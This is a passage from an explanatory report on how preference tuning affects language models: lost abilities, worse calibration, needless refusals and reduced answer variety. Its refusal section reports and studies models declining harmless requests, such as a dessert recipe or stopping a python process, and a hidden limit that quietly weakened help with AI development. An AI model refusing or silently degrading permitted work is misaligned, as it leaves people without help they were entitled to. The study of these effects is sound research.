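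A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its usual strength, but scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the tuned model with the starting model only on answers to customers' requests. A model can stay close to its starting behaviour on those and still change on reading tests.

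In Anthropic's early tests, the effect of RLHF depended on model size. Bai and colleagues tested seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered the small models' average scores. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same when it did. That pattern fits the argument that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. The main exception was TriviaQA, a test of recalled facts, on which even the large models did not improve.

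Size may not fully explain the difference. Almost all the human comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited large models better. The multiple-choice format also helped large models and hurt small ones.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using multiple-choice exam questions. The average score was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it, but scores in some subjects changed a lot, in both directions. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. On a 60-question exam, a change of 13 points is only eight questions, so some of these changes were probably due to chance. The prompts for both versions included worked examples, so the comparison is a reasonable test of GPT-4's knowledge, but not of how easily people could get it to use that knowledge.

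### Lost or only hidden

A lower score does not have to mean that an ability has gone. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt sets and answers accordingly. Its output is then a mixture:

probability of an answer = sum over possible tasks of (probability of the task, given the prompt × probability of the answer, given the task and prompt)

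Tuning can change how likely a model is to treat a prompt as a particular task without changing how well it does that task. Suppose a model translates correctly 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as a translation task, and never otherwise. If tuning lowers the probability that it treats the prompt as a translation task from 95% to 50%, accuracy falls from about 86% to 45%, although the model can translate as well as before.

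To test the idea, Kotha and colleagues changed prompts to look less like the tuning data while still requiring the same skill. For small models that had learned to predict numbers from examples, they multiplied the example answers by a constant, then divided the model's prediction by the same constant. This recovered part of the lost performance. For chat models, which were tuned mostly on English data, they translated the prompts into other languages. The models regained some of their ability to learn a pattern from examples, and also produced some of the harmful answers that safety tuning had suppressed in English.

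In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the SFT model retained an ability that it no longer used reliably when given only an instruction and a question. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 15.8 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, it scored 35.9, slightly better than GPT-3 did with examples.

The SQuAD loss was harder to undo. Plain RLHF lowered the zero-shot score from 64.3 to 43.7, and adding examples to the prompt raised it only to 52.0, still below GPT-3's 69.8. This doesn't prove the ability was gone, because a better prompt might have raised the score further. Further training is better at revealing a hidden ability, but it can also teach the ability again.

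The distinction matters less to someone who gets a bad answer to an ordinary request than to developers, who may find hidden abilities easier to restore.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

More tuning often costs more. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues, a different group from the one behind URIAL, tuned a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. As its reward rose, its scores on reading comprehension and translation fell. The best remedy they found was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

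averaged weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ × new weight

At λ = 0.5, each weight moves only half as far from its starting value. Averaging the weights gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than the other methods tested, and it needed no further training. Using different proportions in different layers improved the trade-off further.

The loss can also be very uneven. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO on 549 preference pairs, using eight random seeds, and measured accuracy on three tasks with 160 questions each:

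| Task | Required output | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three details from a passage | −0.55 |
| Tool use | A structured request to a program | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels | −30 |

About two-thirds of the pairs taught the model to prefer long, analytical answers, so the routing task, which needs a single label, probably resembled them least. That fits the results, but three tasks are too few to establish the cause. Formatting errors rose and then fell during training, while answers with the wrong content kept increasing, so formatting alone does not explain the loss. The training adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters, which shows that even a small update can seriously damage a narrow skill.

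The choice of preference pairs also affects how much general ability a model loses. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs into four groups by how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer over the other, then ran DPO on each group separately. Scores on general tests fell by 0.08 points with the group that had the smallest differences and by 0.84 with the fourth group. Accuracy at ranking new pairs rose by 3.3 to 4.0 points in all four groups, so the extra forgetting brought no clear benefit.

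Kim and colleagues explain this by the size and usefulness of the updates. More training on a pair teaches the model little if it already strongly favours the preferred answer, while reversing a strong preference for the rejected answer takes a large change to the weights. Pairs of very different lengths also tended to cause more forgetting. The loss was 0.38 points for the group with the most similar lengths, 1.77 for the third group and 1.35 for the fourth.

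Sun and colleagues instead change the safety updates. They use small sets of general tasks to estimate which directions of change in the weights would affect general ability, then remove those directions from each update. For example, if only east–west movement affected general ability, an update of three steps east and four north would become four steps north. The method protects only abilities that the chosen tasks represent, and its mathematics holds only for small updates.

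With SFT followed by DPO, the method raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both were already chat models. The average seems to combine safety tests with tests of knowledge and instruction following, so it does not show how much general ability the method preserved.

Some losses blamed on preference tuning may start earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT alone severely reduced Qwen3-4B's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science. A more cautious form of SFT largely preserved these abilities, even after direct preference optimization (DPO).

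Later stages can also improve factual reliability. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examined the factual claims in answers from Olmo 3 7B. Compared with the SFT version, the DPO version made more claims that the evidence supported, although it refused more often. The final RLVR stage raised the share of supported claims.

Most of these recent experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yuan's used an especially narrow set of tasks. Bai and colleagues warned that small models can give a misleading picture, and their results suggest that larger models lose less ability. But before the InstructGPT team mixed in pretraining text, their 175-billion-parameter model lost more points than the 1.3-billion-parameter model on all four tests in the table above. The newer Olmo 3 32B improved at mathematics, programming and exam questions during DPO. Size alone therefore does not predict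 how much ability a model loses, and the training data and method probably matter at least as much.

### Calibration

Tuning can make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers a worse guide to which answers are right, even if the model answers as many questions correctly as before. Most chat users never see these probabilities, but developers can use them to decide when a person should check an answer.

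The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers by the probability the model gave them, then compares the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were right. If answers with an average probability of 90% are right 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.30. The overall error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. On part of the MMLU exam questions, OpenAI measured an error of 0.007 for GPT-4 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards.

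Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found larger changes in open models. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same kind of test:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
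| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than three points, but calibration error rose at least sevenfold. The tuned models are the developers' finished versions, so the comparison covers all of post-training.

Rewarding correct answers is enough to cause overconfidence. Suppose that, on a set of similar questions, a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and each is right that often, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always chooses A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward of one point for each correct answer therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

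The KL penalty limits this effect. Choosing A earns 0.2 more points on average than choosing B, so by the formula for the optimum, A's probability rises to 77% at β = 0.25 and 99% at β = 0.05. Preference training can distort calibration further if raters favour confident answers, because sounding sure then earns reward even when the model is wrong.

Training without human feedback can damage calibration too. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the all-or-nothing rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) have this effect. Tests that mark answers only right or wrong similarly encourage guessing. Some reinforcement learning methods reduce the problem by rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty, but they don't remove it.

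Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed confident errors through the stages of Tülu 3 8B, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its average probability per token was at least 95%. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
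|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less. It roughly tripled, with increases at all three stages. A 13% error rate does not by itself prove overconfidence, because a probability of 95% per token gives only about 86% for a three-token answer. The paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the same base model (23, 38 and 63), so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

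Chat formatting accounts for some of the change. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones, with and without the chat format:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the changed weights cause most of the overconfidence. Their figures support this only for Mistral, and only narrowly. In the other two models, removing the chat format eliminated most of the extra errors, although the plain-text versions still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models.

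Averaging the weights of the base and tuned models can recover some of the lost accuracy and calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier blended the two sets of weights in different proportions, mainly along a curve between them instead of a straight line. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% and the tuned version 29.1%. A blend with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0% and had a calibration error of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. On MMLU-Pro, the best blends for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B each scored over four points higher than the tuned versions.

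Choosing the best blend of base and tuned weights by its test score makes blending look somewhat better than it is, although an even split also worked well across tests. As the share of base weights rises, however, the model follows instructions less well and produces more toxic text. Developers can also reduce overconfidence by raising the temperature, but this doesn't change the most likely answer, so it can't restore lost accuracy.

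### What would settle it

The clearest test would use a large model with a saved copy from each stage of training. Among open models, OLMo, Instella and some versions of Llama 3.1 have these copies, according to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025). Even these models do not isolate the effect of human feedback if AI models supplied the preferences. To isolate it, researchers would need to train two copies of the same SFT model, one on people's comparisons and the other on an equal amount of further SFT.

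Researchers would then need to find the best prompt for each copy of the model, using questions that are not in the final test. They should also report results for plain requests, since that is what most users type, and mark answers by content instead of exact wording. A loss that appeared only with plain requests would suggest that the model still had the ability but wasn't showing it. If the loss remained with the best prompts and after a little retraining on unrelated examples, that would be much stronger evidence that preference training had erased something.

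## Whether needless refusals come from the method or from its targets

A chat model may decline a harmless question it has the knowledge to answer, or reply evasively. Some critics see these needless refusals as a fault of preference training itself. Others think the training teaches whatever developers reward, so rewarding different behavior would produce a model that refuses less. The first view suggests replacing the method, while the second suggests keeping it and changing its targets.

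### How raters taught a model to say no

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is a well-documented early case. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* of two answers because the team wanted to explore the models' weaknesses fully.

Each of these conversations continued from the harmful answer, so it got worse as it went on. Bai and colleagues explain that this taught the models what to avoid, but that they never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn.

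On these prompts, a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. To reply this way, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. This helps explain why many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues tracked the harmlessness and helpfulness scores separately during training. The harmlessness score rose to the top of the range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed well within its range. They concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

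They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also proposed having crowdworkers choose the best possible reply to a harmful request, so that a model could learn to explain why the request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Crowdworkers would need clearer instructions for this, because in early trials some found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

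Both remedies keep the training method and change what it rewards, which supports the view that needless refusals come from the targets. But the method also contributed, because reinforcement learning optimized most strongly for the score that was easiest to raise.

A simple calculation shows how a target can make refusal the best policy. Suppose a model earns 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses c points for answering a harmful one and gets nothing for refusing. If it judges that a request has probability p of being harmful, it should answer only when

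p < 1 / (1 + c)

If c is 9, the model should refuse whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of harm. If it also loses 2 points for refusing a harmless request, the limit rises to 25%, so it refuses less often. The number of mistakes also depends on how well the model estimates p. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will overestimate p for "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), and refuse to explain how to stop a computer program.

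### What more safety data did to Llama 2

To test the effect of safety data, Meta trained six versions of its Llama 2 chat model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples (*Llama 2*, 2023). More safety data greatly improved answers to risky prompts, as scored by a safety reward model. The average score from a separate helpfulness reward model did not change.

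That average hid a rise in needless refusals. Meta used a classifier to count them on its ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts that were safe but contained alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. The rate rose on both sets as the share of safety data grew. With all the safety data, it was only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but much higher on the borderline set.

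The sample answers suggest why. Meta printed each version's reply to someone who wanted "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, along with scores from the two reward models:

| Safety data used | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Jokes, with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Jokes, with a similar reminder | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, then some milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
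| 50% | A refusal, with advice about humour | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | A refusal, with advice about humour | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The safety reward model gave the refusals far higher scores than the jokes. Meta presented this as the model learning not to write offensive content, but the same pattern appears in one of its examples of excessive caution. The prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data described a food, and its answer scored 0.53 for safety. The version trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan, and its answer scored 0.92. If the reward model scored responses to other harmless requests the same way, training with it would have taught the model to refuse them. That would be a fault in the target, though a few examples don't show how common such scores were.

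The experiment provides less evidence about reinforcement learning than it first appears to, because Meta describes varying the safety data in the RLHF stage but refers to its SFT procedure for the training recipe. Other work confirms that SFT alone can cause needless refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that training models on examples of safe replies to dangerous requests can make them block over 95% of unsafe prompts on some tests, but also makes them decline harmless ones.

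A model's size also affects how hard it is to avoid needless refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to be comparably safe, and that it was harder to balance harmful answers against needless refusals in the smaller models. This is probably because smaller models are worse at telling dangerous requests from similar harmless ones.

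### Prompts that only look dangerous

Ordinary requests rarely trigger needless refusals, so researchers write prompts that are likely to. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech, and others mention violence in a video game or ask for private details about a fictional character. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly changing the safe ones, to identify models that do well on the safe questions only because they never refuse.

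Three of the researchers marked the answers by hand. An answer that refused but also helped, such as one that objected to "killing time" and then suggested ways to pass it, counted as a partial refusal. These were the results on the safe questions:

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
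| Mistral 7B Instruct without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals by 24 percentage points without changing the model's weights, which means much of the problem came from instructions that Meta could delete. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised it. But Llama 2 still fully refused 14% of the questions without the prompt, and those refusals must have come from its training.

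GPT-4 had also gone through RLHF, but it refused far fewer safe questions than Llama 2 and answered only one of the unsafe ones. RLHF therefore doesn't have to cause refusals on the scale seen in Llama 2. GPT-4's mistakes were concentrated in questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. It fully refused 52% of these questions.

*OR-Bench* (2024) applies the same idea on a much larger scale than XSTest. It counts a refusal as needless if a safe and plausible answer was possible, even for borderline cases such as a shopkeeper asking about popular shoplifting methods. An automated pipeline produced its 80,000 prompts, which span ten categories and look toxic but are meant to be harmless. People cannot check so many prompts individually, so some may be less clearly harmless than XSTest's.

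The XSTest scores are for models from 2023, but models still differ widely. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench and found needless-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. These rates were almost uncorrelated with how often the models complied with harmful requests (−0.03), so refusing more harmless requests was no sign that a model was safer. With only 21 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Comparing different companies' models also cannot show what would happen if one developer made the same model stricter.

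### Refusal rates in 2026

By 2026, some commercial models almost never refused the harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results for requests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. Some of the requests were harmful, and others were appropriate to answer:

| Model | Needless refusals, no system prompt | Needless refusals, Claude.ai | Safe replies to harmful requests, no system prompt | Safe replies to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
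|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, adds a system prompt that includes safety instructions. With this prompt, every model replied safely to more of the harmful requests and refused slightly more of the harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, safe replies rose by almost five percentage points, while needless refusals rose by a third of a point. The weights were the same with and without the prompt, so Anthropic chose this part of the trade-off after training.

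These rates cannot be compared directly with XSTest scores, because Anthropic says its harmless requests concern sensitive subjects but does not describe them as designed to trick a model into refusing. Needless refusals may also cluster in a few subjects. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, refused only 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, those refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A chemist or security engineer could therefore face a much higher refusal rate than this average. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

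The table also leaves out Anthropic's separate safety filters, called classifiers, which can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. When they blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions never switched models. Some of the requests that did cause a switch were presumably dangerous. For current models, a needless refusal may therefore have nothing to do with preference training. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the model, its system prompt or a filter was responsible.

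### Rewarding a better answer

Developers have also tried to reduce needless refusals by changing what they reward. Later in 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. An AI model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons replace human judgements about harm in reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted the model to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

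Crowdworkers judged the Constitutional AI models less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant at a similar level of helpfulness. But Anthropic had told them to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones when both were harmless, which favoured the new models. Because Constitutional AI changed both the target of training and the source of the judgements used in it, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

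*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) isolates the wording of the target more closely. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on different numbers of example replies to harmful requests. Some replies only stated a refusal, some only gave the reasons for it, and some did both. The resulting models answered this share of XSTest's safe questions:

| Example replies | 256 examples | 512 examples | 1,024 examples |
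|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| Refusal and reasons | 39% | 37% | 36% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 71% |

None of these models complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of two harmful sets, so they differed little in safety despite their large differences on safe questions. Those large differences probably arose because a model can give a stock refusal to any request that contains an alarming word, while an explanation has to fit the particular request. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience with "I can't answer that". Still, even the best of these models failed to answer about a quarter of the safe questions.

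OpenAI changed the target of reinforcement learning for GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

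With the new method, called safe completions, the reward depends on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation of why it cannot. These invented scores show how the formula would rank four replies to a borderline request:

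| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General advice and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Detailed advice that slightly breaks the rules | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal now earns little reward even when the request is dangerous, and refusing a harmless request loses almost all of the reward. The last row shows that a model could earn more by breaking the rules slightly than by giving the best safe answer, unless the safety score falls steeply for small violations.

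Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. An AI grader scored their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for the other two kinds.

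The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about needless refusals, because the grading scale gave bare refusals the lowest score and gave more points for safety advice or alternatives, which the new method specifically rewards. The small gain on harmless prompts is the most relevant result, but it may reflect better answers as well as fewer refusals.

Human reviewers also preferred the new method. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts, some of them harmless, about illegal activities, without seeing OpenAI's safety rules. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the other version 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. In this test, the developer gained helpfulness without losing safety, though Yuan and colleagues did not report a separate rate of needless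 refusals.

Safe completions can also make a model less useful to some people. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give the numbers that o3 had supplied and instead suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist. A licensed professional would have received more direct help from o3.

Another approach is to penalise refusals of harmless requests directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores responses to harmless prompts by averaging the scores of a reward model that favours helpful answers and an AI judge that checks for outright and partial refusals. Like the 2-point penalty in the earlier calculation, this encourages the model to answer when it is unsure, and it still uses reinforcement learning.

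### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Developers who accept some needless refusals argue that refusing a harmless request frustrates one person, while helping with a serious attack could hurt many. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". It loosened some of them for Fable 5.1 but kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. For example, the filters still block searches for security flaws in compiled programs because attackers use this technique more often than defenders do. The commentary in Interconnects called the filters frustrating for users but considered Anthropic consistent and within its rights.

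Needless refusals fall more heavily on people whose ordinary work involves dangerous subjects. A doctor asking about overdoses, a lawyer describing an assault and a security engineer testing an attack may use the same words as someone who means harm. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a June 2026 news report, gives the example of Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Fable 5's filter switched to the older model at the start of almost every session on his account, including one in which the only message was "hello!".

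Telling a model about one's job does not always prevent needless refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt described criminal legal work. Mentioning legal authority could raise refusals further, and the paper cites a similar result in cybersecurity, where models refused more when told that the user had permission. Perhaps the models treated such statements as another sign of danger. Professionals therefore have good reason to doubt that needless refusals are always considered safety decisions.

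Anthropic tries to reduce needless refusals by offering vetted people and organisations Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. This helps professionals who can get approval, but does little for students or independent researchers who cannot.

Some users object more to hidden limits than to refusals. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) criticised Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced language models without telling the user. Ready, who trains small AI models for a travel app, argued that a developer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused or a hidden rule had weakened it. Anthropic had said the limits affected only 0.03% of developers. After further criticism, it made the limits visible and, in a statement to *Wired* quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, apologised for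 making "the wrong tradeoff".

Advocates of open models go further and argue that users should decide what a model may do. They say a company cannot know the needs of every hospital or law firm, and adults should not need its permission to discuss lawful subjects. Mistral came close to this approach with its 7B model. After Röttger and colleagues reported that the model complied with even the most unsafe prompts in XSTest, Mistral explained that it had left the model unmoderated on purpose. It also offered an optional safety prompt, which let anyone running the model choose between fewer needless refusals and fewer dangerous answers.

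This argument is strongest when users bear the risk themselves. It is weaker when an answer could help someone harm others, because the people harmed have no say in the user's choice. Developers' caution is easier to defend then, but it does not justify refusing harmless requests, such as those about a comedy roast or a pudding.

### Models tuned for helpfulness alone

If refusals are a policy choice, a model tuned only to be helpful should rarely refuse. Bai and colleagues trained such models with the same RLHF method, using only comparisons of helpfulness. These models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference training therefore produces strong resistance to harmful requests only if developers include it in the target. Anthropic still makes "helpful-only" versions of its models for testing.

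This is good evidence about refusals in general, but weaker about needless ones. Bai and colleagues measured how easily people could provoke harmful answers, not how often each model refused harmless questions. Mistral 7B Instruct refused almost none of XSTest's safe questions, but it differed from Llama 2 and GPT-4 in many ways besides its safety target.

Developers don't choose each mistake either. Meta chose to reward safe behaviour, and its model applied the lesson too broadly when it withheld a recipe for Christmas crack. Nobody at Meta is likely to have chosen that refusal. Developers can decide how much caution to reward, but a model's ability to distinguish similar requests limits how precisely it can follow that decision. Bai and colleagues saw this in reward models, which did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness when trained mainly on helpfulness, and vice versa. Training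 on a mixture of data taught both, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

Existing experiments show that changing the target matters. OpenAI changed the safety reward and kept the rest of its training the same, while *Refuse without Refusal* changed the wording of example replies. To find out whether the method matters too, researchers would have to keep the target fixed and change the method. They could train copies of one model with the same safety rules and prompts, using SFT for one, DPO for another and RLHF for a third. Training another copy by each method for helpfulness alone would show how often the model refused without any safety target.

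They would then compare needless refusals at the same level of safety, since any model can refuse less by becoming less safe. If RLHF produced more needless refusals than SFT at that level, the method would be part of the cause. The test should include real requests from doctors, lawyers and security staff, with people from those professions judging which ones the models should have answered.

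## Where the loss of variety comes from

Researchers have offered three explanations for tuned models' loss of variety. One is that the training objective concentrates probability on a few answers even when many are good. Another is that raters like familiar text, so training on their choices favours the most conventional answer. The last is that the bias towards certain answers arises in pretraining and tuning only brings it out. All three could be true, but each suggests a different remedy.

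The best-known early evidence comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarization and instruction following, using two base models. The RLHF models did better on prompts unlike those in training, but their summaries were much less varied. Later work often cites this as a general trade-off, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the study found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following.

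### What the objective rewards

For any two answers, the formula for RLHF's ideal result, with β as the strength of the KL penalty, gives

ratio of tuned probabilities = ratio of starting probabilities × exp(reward gap / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to show that even perfect training would often leave a model without varied answers. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, then with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-reward answer ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

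The same arithmetic turns a majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved this for both RLHF and DPO, and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If two answers start out equally likely, the tuned model should give the more popular one this often:

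| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as counteracting the collapse. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a single number, β, sets both how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its starting point and how strongly it keeps the model's answers spread out. Lowering β so that the model can learn more from its rewards therefore also makes the model's answers less varied.

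When every right answer earns the same reward, as in RLVR, the formula keeps the right answers in their starting proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal model stops giving wrong answers. If a base model gives three right answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time, and two wrong ones 25% each, the ideal tuned model in this limit gives the right ones 20%, 44% and 36% of the time.

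Real models can't match this ideal exactly, and the approximations that score best may have little variety. In Dymetman's example, one imperfect model is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in proportion. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second model scores higher on the objective.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing 1 or 2. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula would have left the two numbers in their starting proportions, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Some of the loss of variety must come from the way training searches for the optimum.

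### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that variety would shrink even with a perfect reward model, because people like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have seen before. They use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how familiar it is, and write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

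where α is the strength of the raters' taste for familiar text. Putting this into the formula for the ideal model gives

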